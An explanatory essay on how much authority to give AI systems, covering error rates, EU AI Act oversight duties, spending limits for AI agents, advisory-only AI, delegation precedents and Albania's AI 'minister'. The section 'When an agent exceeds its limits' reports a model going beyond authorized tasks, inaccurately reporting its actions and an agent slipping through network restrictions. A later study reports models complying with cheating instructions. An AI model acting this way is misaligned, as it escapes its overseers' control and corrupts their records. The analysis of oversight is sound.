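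Under the last arrangement, people make the value choices once, in advance, and everyone gets the same rule. An opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no recommends moving in this direction, with people setting criteria, limits and stop rules instead of approving outputs one by one. But policies contain vague words. Software can apply "pay invoices that match an order" without much judgement, but "pay reasonable travel expenses" leaves it to decide what is reasonable. The AI is then deciding within limits, even if the firm says it has only automated its policy.

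### What should settle the choice

Five features of a decision matter most, and greater accuracy changes some of them much more than others.

| Consideration | When people should keep more authority | What greater accuracy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can check the output | When nobody can tell a good output from a bad one | Little, because nobody can show that the system is accurate |
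| Whether anyone can undo the harm | When mistakes are permanent | Permanent mistakes become rarer, but each is as bad as before |
| Whether those affected disagree about values | When they disagree deeply | Almost nothing |
| How many cases there are | When there are few enough to consider properly | A great deal, since a small improvement prevents many mistakes |
| Whether someone can contest the result | When people can't find out about a decision or answer it | Fewer people have grounds to complain, but those who do still need a hearing |

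If a system makes 10,000 decisions and its error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it makes 10 mistakes instead of 100. That is probably good enough to let the system decide how to file emails. But if the mistakes are wrongful evictions, the improvement doesn't help the ten families who still lose their homes, and they need someone who can correct the mistake quickly.

An AI system's accuracy may even make its decisions harder to contest. An appeal officer who knows that the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time will tend to assume that the person in front of her is wrong. She shouldn't, because the system's few mistakes are probably overrepresented among appeals.

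Better predictions can end a disagreement only if it was really about facts, unlike the town's choice between a road and a park.

The same AI system can therefore deserve different amounts of authority in different decisions. Chief Talent Officer gives the example of a personnel manager who lets AI draft answers to common questions about company policy but allows it very little influence over a dismissal. Her skill and the software are the same in both tasks. The article suggests writing down the most influence AI may have over each decision and naming someone who can defend that limit, though it describes this as a management idea nobody has validated.

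Singapore's official guidance on AI agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes a similar approach at Dayos, a company that sells automation software. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
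|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. Its classification of access requests as fully reversible is also doubtful. If the agent lets the wrong employee into the payroll files, he will still know what everyone earns after his access is withdrawn.

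### The case for letting AI decide

It is fairer to compare AI with the officials who would do the work than with a careful official who has plenty of time. People who want a human to decide often make the second comparison.

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year. Its staff get 12 per cent of them wrong and take 14 weeks to decide each one, while software would get 6 per cent wrong and take a day. Keeping the decisions with staff means 600 more mistakes a year and a total wait of about 140,000 weeks for claimants. Anyone who insists on a human decision has to explain what claimants get in return. Giving staff the software's advice would help, but they would probably still make more mistakes than the software alone.

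A rule that a person must approve everything can do a lot of harm through delay, which is easy to overlook. Someone signs and dates a wrong refusal, but nobody decides to leave a particular claimant waiting until March, so nobody has to defend the delay and there is no decision to appeal against.

Software can also be easier to examine than staff. A manager can rerun last year's claims through it with only the claimants' ages changed and see whether the results differ, but she can't ask a caseworker to judge a claim again as though he had never seen it. Once she finds a fault in the software, one correction applies to every later claim.

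This is a strong argument, and an office that rejects it should be able to say why. But the office should first check whether the software's errors are concentrated in one group. Staff make different mistakes from one another, whereas software may make the same mistake about everyone in a group. If 500 of the 600 people it gets wrong have illnesses that come and go, the overall error rate still looks good, but the software may be wrong about almost everyone with such an illness. The office should also check what it counted as the right answer when it measured the 6 per cent. If it used past staff decisions, software that copied all the staff's mistakes would get a perfect score.

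### Spam, a disability benefit and a city's budget

The five considerations give quite different answers in these three cases.

| | Filtering spam | Refusing a disability benefit | Choosing a city's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check it? | Yes, at a glance | Partly, since records are easier to verify than pain | The forecasts, but not the priorities |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Usually | Back pay restores money but not a lost home | Next year's council can restore a grant but may not be able to buy back land |
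| Do people disagree about values? | Rarely | The law settles the main rule but not every doubtful case | Deeply |
| How many cases are there? | Thousands a day in one firm | Thousands a year | One a year |
| Can someone contest it? | The recipient can, but usually not the sender | Yes, if the claimant knows the reasons and can manage an appeal | Yes, at meetings and elections |

For spam, the AI should decide and the recipient should be able to reverse its decision. If a firm receives 10,000 emails a day, a person spending three seconds on each would need more than eight hours and would be reading everyone's email. The filter's threshold should reflect how bad each mistake is. If hiding a real message is 99 times as bad as letting a spam message through, the formula for thresholds gives 99/(99 + 1), so the filter should hide a message only when it is more than 99 per cent likely to be spam.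 If deleting a real message is ten times as bad as hiding it, the threshold for deletion is about 99.9 per cent.

People can reasonably disagree even about how much authority a spam filter should have. A charity whose appeals land in the spam folder loses donations and may never know why. Some would give senders a right to challenge the filter's decisions, while others would refuse because spammers would use the same procedure to learn how to get past the filter.

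For the disability benefit, a good arrangement would treat grants and refusals differently, much as California's law on health insurers does. Software could grant the clearest claims, but a person would have to make every refusal. Suppose staff have 5,000 hours for 10,000 claims, or 30 minutes each. If the software grants 6,000 of them, staff have 75 minutes for each of the remaining 4,000. When the medical evidence is doubtful, two officers could judge the claim separately before either sees the software's suggestion.

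Sending officers the 4,000 claims is a kind of advice, because they will know that the software did not grant those claims. The office could hide which claims these are by mixing in a few hundred that the software would have granted. If officers refuse many of the added claims, either they have become too suspicious or the software grants claims too readily, and the office should find out which.

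Leaving refusals to software and relying on appeals would be worse. Many people don't appeal, and the illness that led someone to claim may also prevent her from filling in the forms. But someone who cares most about delay could defend automatic refusals if the office paid each claimant until a person had heard her appeal. That would move most of the risk from claimants to taxpayers. A taxpayer might also object to the one-sided arrangement, since if 2 per cent of the 6,000 automatic grants are mistaken, 120 people receive money they aren't entitled to. Susienka's argument for human decisions in high-stakes cases would support a human refusal even if the software were more accurate, though people will differ on how much accuracy to give up to have a person decide.

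AI should advise on the city's budget, but the council should decide it. Even an excellent forecast that £2 million would keep three libraries open or run night buses for a year wouldn't show which the city should prefer. The council also doesn't need software to save time on the decision, because there is only one budget and councillors can spend hundreds of hours on it. Once they have passed it, software can apply some of their policies. For example, if the council decides to repair the most dangerous roads first and says how to measure danger, software can rank 2,000 potholes for repair.

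Real councils may serve whoever lobbies them best, and software that surveyed every resident might do better. A council could reasonably publish the software's budget next to its own. But someone would still have to decide how to weigh 1,000 people who depend on a night bus against 20,000 who would slightly prefer a library, and if the councillors didn't, the software's designers would.

### The oversight duties in the EU AI Act

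The EU's AI Act sets no special oversight duties for an ordinary spam filter, but its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets essential services such as public benefits. The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, who develop them, and deployers, who use them.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

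The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. If deployers have reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. When a system on the high-risk list makes or assists a decision about someone, the deployer must inform that person, who otherwise couldn't contest its use.

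Neither article requires a person to approve every output, so a deployer could comply while letting AI decide within limits, although Article 22 of the GDPR may separately restrict the decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can drop it for police, border and asylum work, where a false match could do most damage.

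*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and setting that cause people to over-rely on a system. The criticism seems right. A provider can warn a benefits officer about automation bias on every screen, but she won't have time to resist it if her employer gives her four minutes per claim.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the December date covers access to essential services. Public bodies may have longer. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) refers to a separate rule for systems that public authorities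 use, and *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for some of them. Someone refused a benefit by a government office that uses an older system could therefore wait longer for these protections than someone refused a bank loan.

### Limits for AI agents

An AI agent's output can be the action itself, so the agent may have taken ten steps before anyone reads about the first. A person who wants authority over the agent therefore has to exercise most of it before the agent starts acting.

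Suppose the firm's agent may pay up to £500 at a time without approval. That sounds modest, but 400 such payments a day come to £200,000. The agent could also settle a £2,000 invoice in four parts, perhaps only because its instructions told it to clear the queue. The firm needs several limits together:

- The agent may pay only suppliers that a person has already approved, which stops payments to invented companies.
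- It may spend £500 on one payment and £20,000 in a day, so if someone reviews the account every five working days, it can't lose more than £100,000 before anyone looks.
- A person must approve any step that the firm can't reverse, such as a transfer to a bank account the supplier has only just provided.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends limits of this kind. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records that the government launched the framework in January, and IMDA published an expanded version in May. The framework is guidance for organisations and creates no legal duties. It distinguishes what an agent can do, such as read a file or send money, from how freely the agent chooses its steps, and an organisation can restrict either. An agent that plans freely but can only read files may be safer than one that follows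 a fixed script but can delete them.

IMDA also says that people should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. Otherwise a clerk who can't approve a £50,000 payment could have her agent do it. Permissions should normally expire and should not pass from one agent to another. If the agent asks for approval and no one answers, the system should refuse the action, which reverses the decision by default in the house buyer's case.

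The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but a firm that applied this to every payment would again have a clerk with 400 payments to approve. Elsewhere the framework describes a more workable arrangement, in which people approve only payments above a set amount. It also advises firms to track how often reviewers override the agent, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything. Planting faulty invoices would be a better test.

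Firms with several AI agents have to decide in advance which one prevails when they conflict. IMDA's example is a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Both may be acting within their limits, and one could promise a customer a refund that the other refuses.

### When an agent exceeds its limits

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform, without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters, adds that OpenAI gave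 no new release date.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Both changes may come from the same tendency. For example, an agent that keeps going after a website rejects its password might find the correct one in the user's notes, which is useful, or use a colleague's, which is dangerous. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was difficult to find. The press accounts give no figures, so it is hard to know how often the model overstepped.

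The case shows that a limit written into an agent's instructions works only as long as the agent follows them. A firm that wants to stop its agent from spending more than £500 can have its bank reject larger payments, so that the limit depends on the bank rather than the agent. IMDA prefers access controls like this because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions. Terminal 3, a data company in the framework, describes a payroll agent with such a control. Before each monthly run, the personnel director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it.

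Controls outside the agent can fail too. Digital Trends describes another OpenAI agent that got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI then temporarily halted similar work. A gap matters more when the agent is capable enough to find it and persistent enough to use it. Firms therefore still need agents that tend to respect limits, along with barriers for when they don't.

Appeals and audits depend on knowing what happened, so they can fail if an agent reports its actions inaccurately. A reviewer therefore needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as a bank statement.

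### An adviser that cannot act

If agents are so hard to limit, developers could build advanced AI that doesn't act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving the probability that each answer is true. They expect the system to help human scientists, help researchers build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail on AI agents by estimating the harm a proposed action might cause.

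The proposal keeps the interval between an output and an action, in which someone can refuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that a system trained only to understand has no goal of its own, and so no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. If developers can build such a system, it would remove one of the main worries about powerful agents. But the paper is a research plan, and a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), still treats as a serious question whether training could produce a dangerous system before it reaches the intended one.

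Bengio and colleagues describe the guardrail as deciding whether to allow an action, based on the risk people are willing to tolerate. If it blocks actions automatically, it makes decisions as well as giving advice, although it can only veto actions, not start them. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows those with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm. If all 10,000 came just under that limit, about ten a day would still cause serious harm, so whoever chose the limit has made a large decision.

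A more basic objection is that an adviser governs anyway if people always follow its advice. If a city council adopts every budget its adviser suggests, it matters little to residents that the adviser has no power to sign them. Part of the answer is that councillors can follow advice often without being influenced by it. They can also stop following an adviser more easily than they can stop an agent that controls the city's bank account, as long as they still know how to draw up a budget themselves. But an adviser with no goals can still have a great deal of influence, because the effect of its advice doesn't depend on a motive.

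Predictions that change what they predict show this most clearly. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. Depositors stay calm if it publishes a 5 per cent risk but rush to withdraw their money if it publishes 90 per cent, so either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it had no effect on events. This would prevent it from steering the outcome through its choice of forecast, but a regulator also needs to know what will happen when people read the forecast.

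*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead proposes a system that may predict the effects of its own answers but is never rewarded for those effects in training. Where several answers would each come true if published, the paper suggests a rule for choosing the safer one when appropriate. That seems sensible for the bank, since almost everyone would prefer the 5 per cent forecast. The choice would be harder if the two forecasts named different winners of an election. Each could be honest and come true if published, so whoever wrote the rule would help to pick the winner.

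## Why handing over a decision is a political act

Writing a rule that helps to pick the winner of an election is plainly political. Setting up software to rank potholes or sort benefit claims looks more like office administration, but an argument with three premises suggests that it is political too:

1. Public decisions distribute benefits and burdens among people who disagree about how to share them.
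2. Transferring such a decision changes whose judgement counts and who has to answer for the result.
3. Someone with power chooses to make the transfer and sets its terms.

Handing over a decision is a political act, even when the task looks technical. "Political" here means using power over other people to settle something they disagree about, so they can reasonably ask for a justification. Such an act can be sensible, and it need not favour any party.

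### Testing the premises

The first premise has exceptions. A payroll program that deducts 20 per cent tax from a civil servant's salary distributes money only as Parliament has already decided. But people can easily mistake a disputed choice for arithmetic. From 2015, an Australian welfare department used software to look for people it had overpaid. The software divided each person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly across 26 fortnights.

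Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. The software would divide her earnings by 26 and treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The department would then ask her to repay benefits, and she would have to show that she didn't owe the money, even though the department had never established that she did. Under this scheme, known as Robodebt, the department wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme neither fair nor legal.

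The second premise can hold even when software decides as the staff would have done. In the first benefits office, the recommendations changed only about 2 decisions in 100, but if the office let the software decide alone, a claimant could no longer ask an official why she had refused him. The change can also be an improvement, since a minister who balances ten aims in private may be harder to question than an agency with one published target.

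The terms on which a decision is handed to a system can matter more than the system itself. *AI in Government*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, discusses an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency planned to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Software could help find obsolete rules, a job people in Ireland have done without taking sides. But officials who start with a target of half have already decided that many working rules must go. Schneier and Sanders oppose the administration, but a supporter of deregulation could accept their point that the AI would be used to advance its sponsors' aims.

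### Whether this makes everything political

A critic could reply that a council also spends public money when it buys a printer. If that purchase is political, the word "political" no longer helps anyone decide what needs debate.

The premises exclude more cases than this objection implies. Hardly anyone disagrees about printers, and the house buyer who agreed to pay whatever her surveyor named gave up only her own choice. The remaining cases are political to different degrees. A council can let an engineer choose the concrete for a bridge, even though a cheaper mix that wears out sooner moves some of the cost to later taxpayers. It seems better to admit that this choice is slightly political but not worth a meeting than to deny that it is political at all. But letting software decide which families a social worker visits deserves a public debate.

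The other common objection is that many transfers happen without anyone choosing them. For example, the recruitment software came to reject 450 applicants through a series of small changes to save time, and nobody decided that it should.

This is a good objection to the third premise. Such drift can have a political effect on a public service before anyone has performed a political act. But that changes once someone who could stop the drift knows about it and lets it continue. Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent help explain why. If the head of a benefits office knows that her staff approve every recommendation unread, and she could easily change the procedure, keeping it is her choice. If she doesn't know, she may still be at fault for not finding out.

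### What the European courts have allowed

European judges have applied a version of the second premise since 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, ran a scheme to even out the cost of scrap metal. Steel firms paid levies that subsidised imported scrap, and the High Authority let two private-law bodies run the scheme's finances. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment.

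In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice annulled the demand. The High Authority had given the Brussels bodies more freedom than it had itself, because only the High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court. The Court also held that an authority may transfer clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use strictly against objective criteria, but may not transfer wide discretion over economic policy, because such a transfer "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate".

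The Court later applied this less strictly. In 2014 it upheld the power of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to impose emergency bans on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The agency had some discretion, but legislation set the conditions for using it and courts could review the agency's decisions.

These cases were about outside bodies, but officials could ask the same question about software. If they tell a program to pay "reasonable" travel expenses and can't say what counts as reasonable, they have let the program decide part of the policy.

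*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002) concerned the opposite situation, in which officials kept the decision and rejected expert advice. Farmers fed animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The EU's member states, acting through the Council, banned this use in 1998 because they feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people and make related medicines less effective. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer, the drug's only producer, argued that the evidence did not justify a ban.

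The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It reasoned that the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Estlund gives a very similar reply to experts who claim a right to rule.

The judgment also limits officials. If they depart from the committee's opinion, they must explain why, and their reasons must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. This condition is sensible, but officials who aren't scientists will need help from other experts to meet it, and they may be tempted to look for experts who agree with them.

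### The case for giving decisions away

Politicians sometimes have good reasons to transfer a decision. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election, since hiring picks up quickly and the higher inflation arrives after the vote. Workers and firms who expect this will raise wages and prices in advance, so the country may get the inflation without the extra jobs. A minister's promise to resist isn't very credible, because the temptation will return at the next election. She can make it more credible by giving the decision to people who don't stand for election.

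In 1997, the British government handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England. Ministers still set the inflation target, now 2 per cent, and a committee of nine chooses the interest rate needed to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 developed countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and employment were not clearly worse. This is only a correlation, and voters who particularly dislike inflation may cause both the independence and the low inflation.

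*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) models which tasks suit unelected officials. In the model, results depend on ability and effort. A politician wants results just good enough for re-election, while an official wants her profession to think she is able. If nobody knows how much ability a policymaker has, a little extra effort is unlikely to decide an election, so the politician doesn't try as hard. The official still gains from every improvement in her results. In the model, officials are therefore better suited to technical tasks where ability matters more than effort or is very uncertain.

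The model gives no general answer about who should handle redistribution, because the best choice depends on what instructions the official can receive. But politicians always prefer to keep redistributive tasks, so they may keep a decision that officials would make better. A politician's refusal to delegate is therefore weak evidence that the task needs an elected decision-maker.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is more concerned with legitimacy. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he argues that legislators should give a task to an independent agency only under conditions such as these:

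- they can state a clear goal and monitor progress towards it;
- the public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable;
- elected politicians would find it hard to keep a promise to pursue it;
- there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work;
- the agency won't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

Even central banks have trouble meeting the last condition. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Bank of England created money to buy bonds, which raised the prices of shares and other assets. According to the Bank's 2012 analysis, the top 5 per cent of households held about 40 per cent of household financial assets outside pensions. The Bank argued that most people would have been worse off without the policy, which may well be true, but the policy still helped some people much more than others.

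This case for delegation carries over only partly to AI. Public bodies mostly want software that decides benefit claims because it is fast and cheap, not because officials can't keep a promise. Speed is a benefit, but it needs a separate defence. The case does apply to corruption, since a minister who promises to award contracts fairly may later want to help a friend.

### When advice becomes binding

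Who sits on an expert panel matters more to politicians when the law attaches consequences to the panel's advice. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the vaccine committee from the *Braidwood* footnote, is an example. Once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts one of its recommendations, most insurers must cover the vaccine without charge. In the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) list programmes for children, veterans and people on low incomes that also depend on the committee's work.

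In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee and began appointing his own. He had called the old members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without a committee vote.

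The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March, a federal judge found that the new committee and the January cuts were probably unlawful (Murphy, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Federal law requires advisory committees' membership to be "fairly balanced", and he concluded that this one's was not (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). By his most generous count, only six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience in vaccines. He suspended 13 appointments, the January cuts and votes from three of the committee's meetings.

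Both sides told the court that the committee was advisory, but for opposite purposes. The government argued that Kennedy could therefore change the vaccine schedule without it. The medical groups needed the committee to count as advisory because the balance requirement covers only advisory committees. Murphy (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, had asked about the committee's status because of a remark in the *Braidwood* judgment that the Preventive Services Task Force "ceased to be an advisory committee in 2010", when its grades began to bind insurers. If that is right, a panel can escape the balance requirement by becoming more powerful, which seems backwards.

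The government's own motion shows that calling a committee advisory does little to establish how much power it has. Woodward and Zorn argue that the committee's recommendations "bind no one until the Director adopts them", so its membership by itself harms nobody. Yet they open by complaining that the judge has frozen "the architecture of the national immunization system". Both descriptions are accurate, because the committee can't impose a recommendation, but the laws that refer to it make it hard for anyone else to supply one.

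Ron Kroening, 63, paid $40 for a new flu vaccine that regulators had approved in August 2026, because his insurer would not cover it without the committee's recommendation. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, a recommendation in December 2026 could make coverage compulsory from January 2028 for insurance plans that run by calendar year, while one issued a month later could delay it until January 2029. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that people on Medicare don't have this problem, because Congress wrote flu vaccine coverage directly into law.

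The government has appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief judge of the appeals court said the order did not explain why blocking them was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The committee had not met since the March order. Late in the year it was still frozen and Kennedy had seated no replacements, Money Talks News reports.

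The government has a reasonable complaint about the remedy. Murphy suspended some members he had not found unqualified, because he thought the whole selection process was tainted. Woodward and Zorn object that judges will now vet advisers across the government. Murphy's order moved part of the decision about who counts as an expert from an official who answers to an elected president to a judge appointed for life. Still, if judges never reviewed appointments, the legal requirement of balance would have very little force.

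The same contest has unfolded more slowly at the Preventive Services Task Force. In *Braidwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court read the panel's statutory independence mainly as independence from members' universities, hospitals and professional associations, so the Secretary can dismiss members at will. When the judgment came out in 2025, former members told the news outlet NOTUS that no secretary had ever fired a member.

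Kennedy removed the chair and vice chair of the preventive services task force in May 2026. By then half of the panel's 16 seats were empty and it had not met for more than a year (Luhby, *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*, 2026). In his letters, Kennedy cited uncertainty that could threaten the validity of the panel's future actions, but he did not say what it was. Two former leaders said the administration had stopped the panel from publishing a recommendation in favour of self-testing for cervical cancer (HealthDay, *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force*, 2026). In September Kennedy named eight new members (KSL, *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*).

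Robert F. Kennedy Jr. invited specialists such as cardiologists and radiologists to apply to a preventive care panel that had consisted mainly of primary care doctors. Luhby (2026), in *RFK Jr. wants to add specialists to preventive care panel*, quotes him calling the panel "lackadaisical", although its supporters say he had sidelined it. Specialists know their own fields better, but the panel covers 92 topics, and a former chair worried that they would think too much about treatment and too little about prevention. People can reasonably disagree about the right mix, and whoever chooses it will influence which tests insurers have to pay for, even without voting on them.

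Congress could end the fight over seats on the panel by making its grades purely advisory again. But someone would still have to decide what insurers must cover, and if Kennedy made that decision, the panel's experts would have less influence than they have now.

### Taking a decision back from the credit rating agencies

Congress did reverse a transfer of this kind in finance. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's began as publishers that sold opinions on whether borrowers would repay. Investors could ignore them until 1936, when US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to calculate how much capital brokers needed, and other regulators followed.

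Ratings then affected even people who didn't believe them. Under a 2001 rule, a US bank with $100 million of mortgage-backed securities needed about $1.6 million of capital against them if they had the top rating, AAA, and $8 million if they were rated BBB. A banker who thought the AAA securities were no safer than the BBB ones could still save $6.4 million of capital by buying the AAA ones.

The companies that issued the securities usually paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. When investors sued, the agencies defended their ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech. They had the legal protection of advisers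 even though regulators had given them much of the power to decide.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness instead. The bank regulator's replacement rule requires a bank to judge for itself whether a borrower has adequate capacity to repay. The agencies had one year to review their rules, but the SEC was still removing references in 2023.

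The reversal was also incomplete. Banks may still consult ratings, and many private contracts and investment funds still rely on them. A small bank with two analysts can hardly assess 500 bonds on its own, so it will probably keep following the agencies. Section 939A removed the ratings' legal force in federal rules, but banks need enough expertise of their own to depend on them less. A public body that hands a task to software and dismisses the staff who understood the task will have the same difficulty acting independently of the software.

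### Delegation and blame

People with power may also hand over a decision to avoid blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four. The first person could split 20 points equally, or keep 9, give 9 to the second person and leave 1 for each of the other two. He could also let the second person choose between these splits. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to take points away from anyone else in the group.

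When the second person chose the unfair split, recipients punished mostly the second person, even though the first had handed the choice to someone who would gain from being unfair. Decision-makers seem to have expected this, since more than half delegated when recipients could punish, compared with about one in six when they couldn't. The stakes were small and the participants were strangers, so the size of the effect may differ in a ministry, though ministers face much more blame than these participants did.

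An AI system may make it easier to ask for something improper without saying so. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When people delegated the reporting to a machine by setting its goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty. They could get dishonest reports without explicitly telling the machine to lie.

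The researchers also had people give written instructions to human agents and to language models. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, the models complied more than 90 per cent of the time and people only about 40 per cent. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, and cheating an experimenter out of small sums is very different from misusing public office. The result about goals is still worrying, because governments often give instructions in the form of goals. A minister could tell an agency's software to recover more overpayments and never learn, or want to learn, how it did so.

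### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders. He said it would make them entirely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, though the government gave no details about human oversight. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition called Diella's appointment as a minister unconstitutional.

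Diella had much less power than the announcement suggested. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, and gave the system itself no responsibilities. Under the Albanian constitution, a minister must be someone eligible to sit in parliament, which a program is not. In the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister described bringing AI into procurement as a target for the autumn of the following year.

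24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message in November 2026. Rama then announced a second system, Gjoni, for specific procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, contrary to the original idea. That is an improvement, because a losing bidder who can read every page can find an error that would stay hidden in a sealed system.

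The original plan had some logic, because Albanian politicians have a commitment problem with public contracts, much as finance ministers do with interest rates, and software can't be bribed. But the people who write a tender can decide the result before the software processes any bids. If an official requires bidders to have built three tunnels of exactly 2.4 kilometres, and only his cousin's firm has done so, that firm will win the contract even if the software applies the criteria correctly.

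The agency that developed Diella is under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Albanians might therefore want to know who controls Diella's criteria, even though the investigation doesn't prove guilt or show that anyone tampered with the system. Calling the system a minister may also confuse Albanians about whom to blame, although the decree names Rama.

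### Algocracy and gradual disempowerment

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worries about rule by algorithm even when nobody is corrupt. He uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate public decisions need both good results and a procedure that people can take part in and understand. As algorithms become more accurate and complicated, governments have more reason to use them, even though citizens are less able to understand them.

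Danaher considers whether to resist the systems or accommodate them. Resisting them would mean giving up their benefits, some of which could save lives. Accommodating them would mean keeping people involved, through human review or technology that helps citizens understand and monitor decisions. He doubts that either response fully solves the problem.

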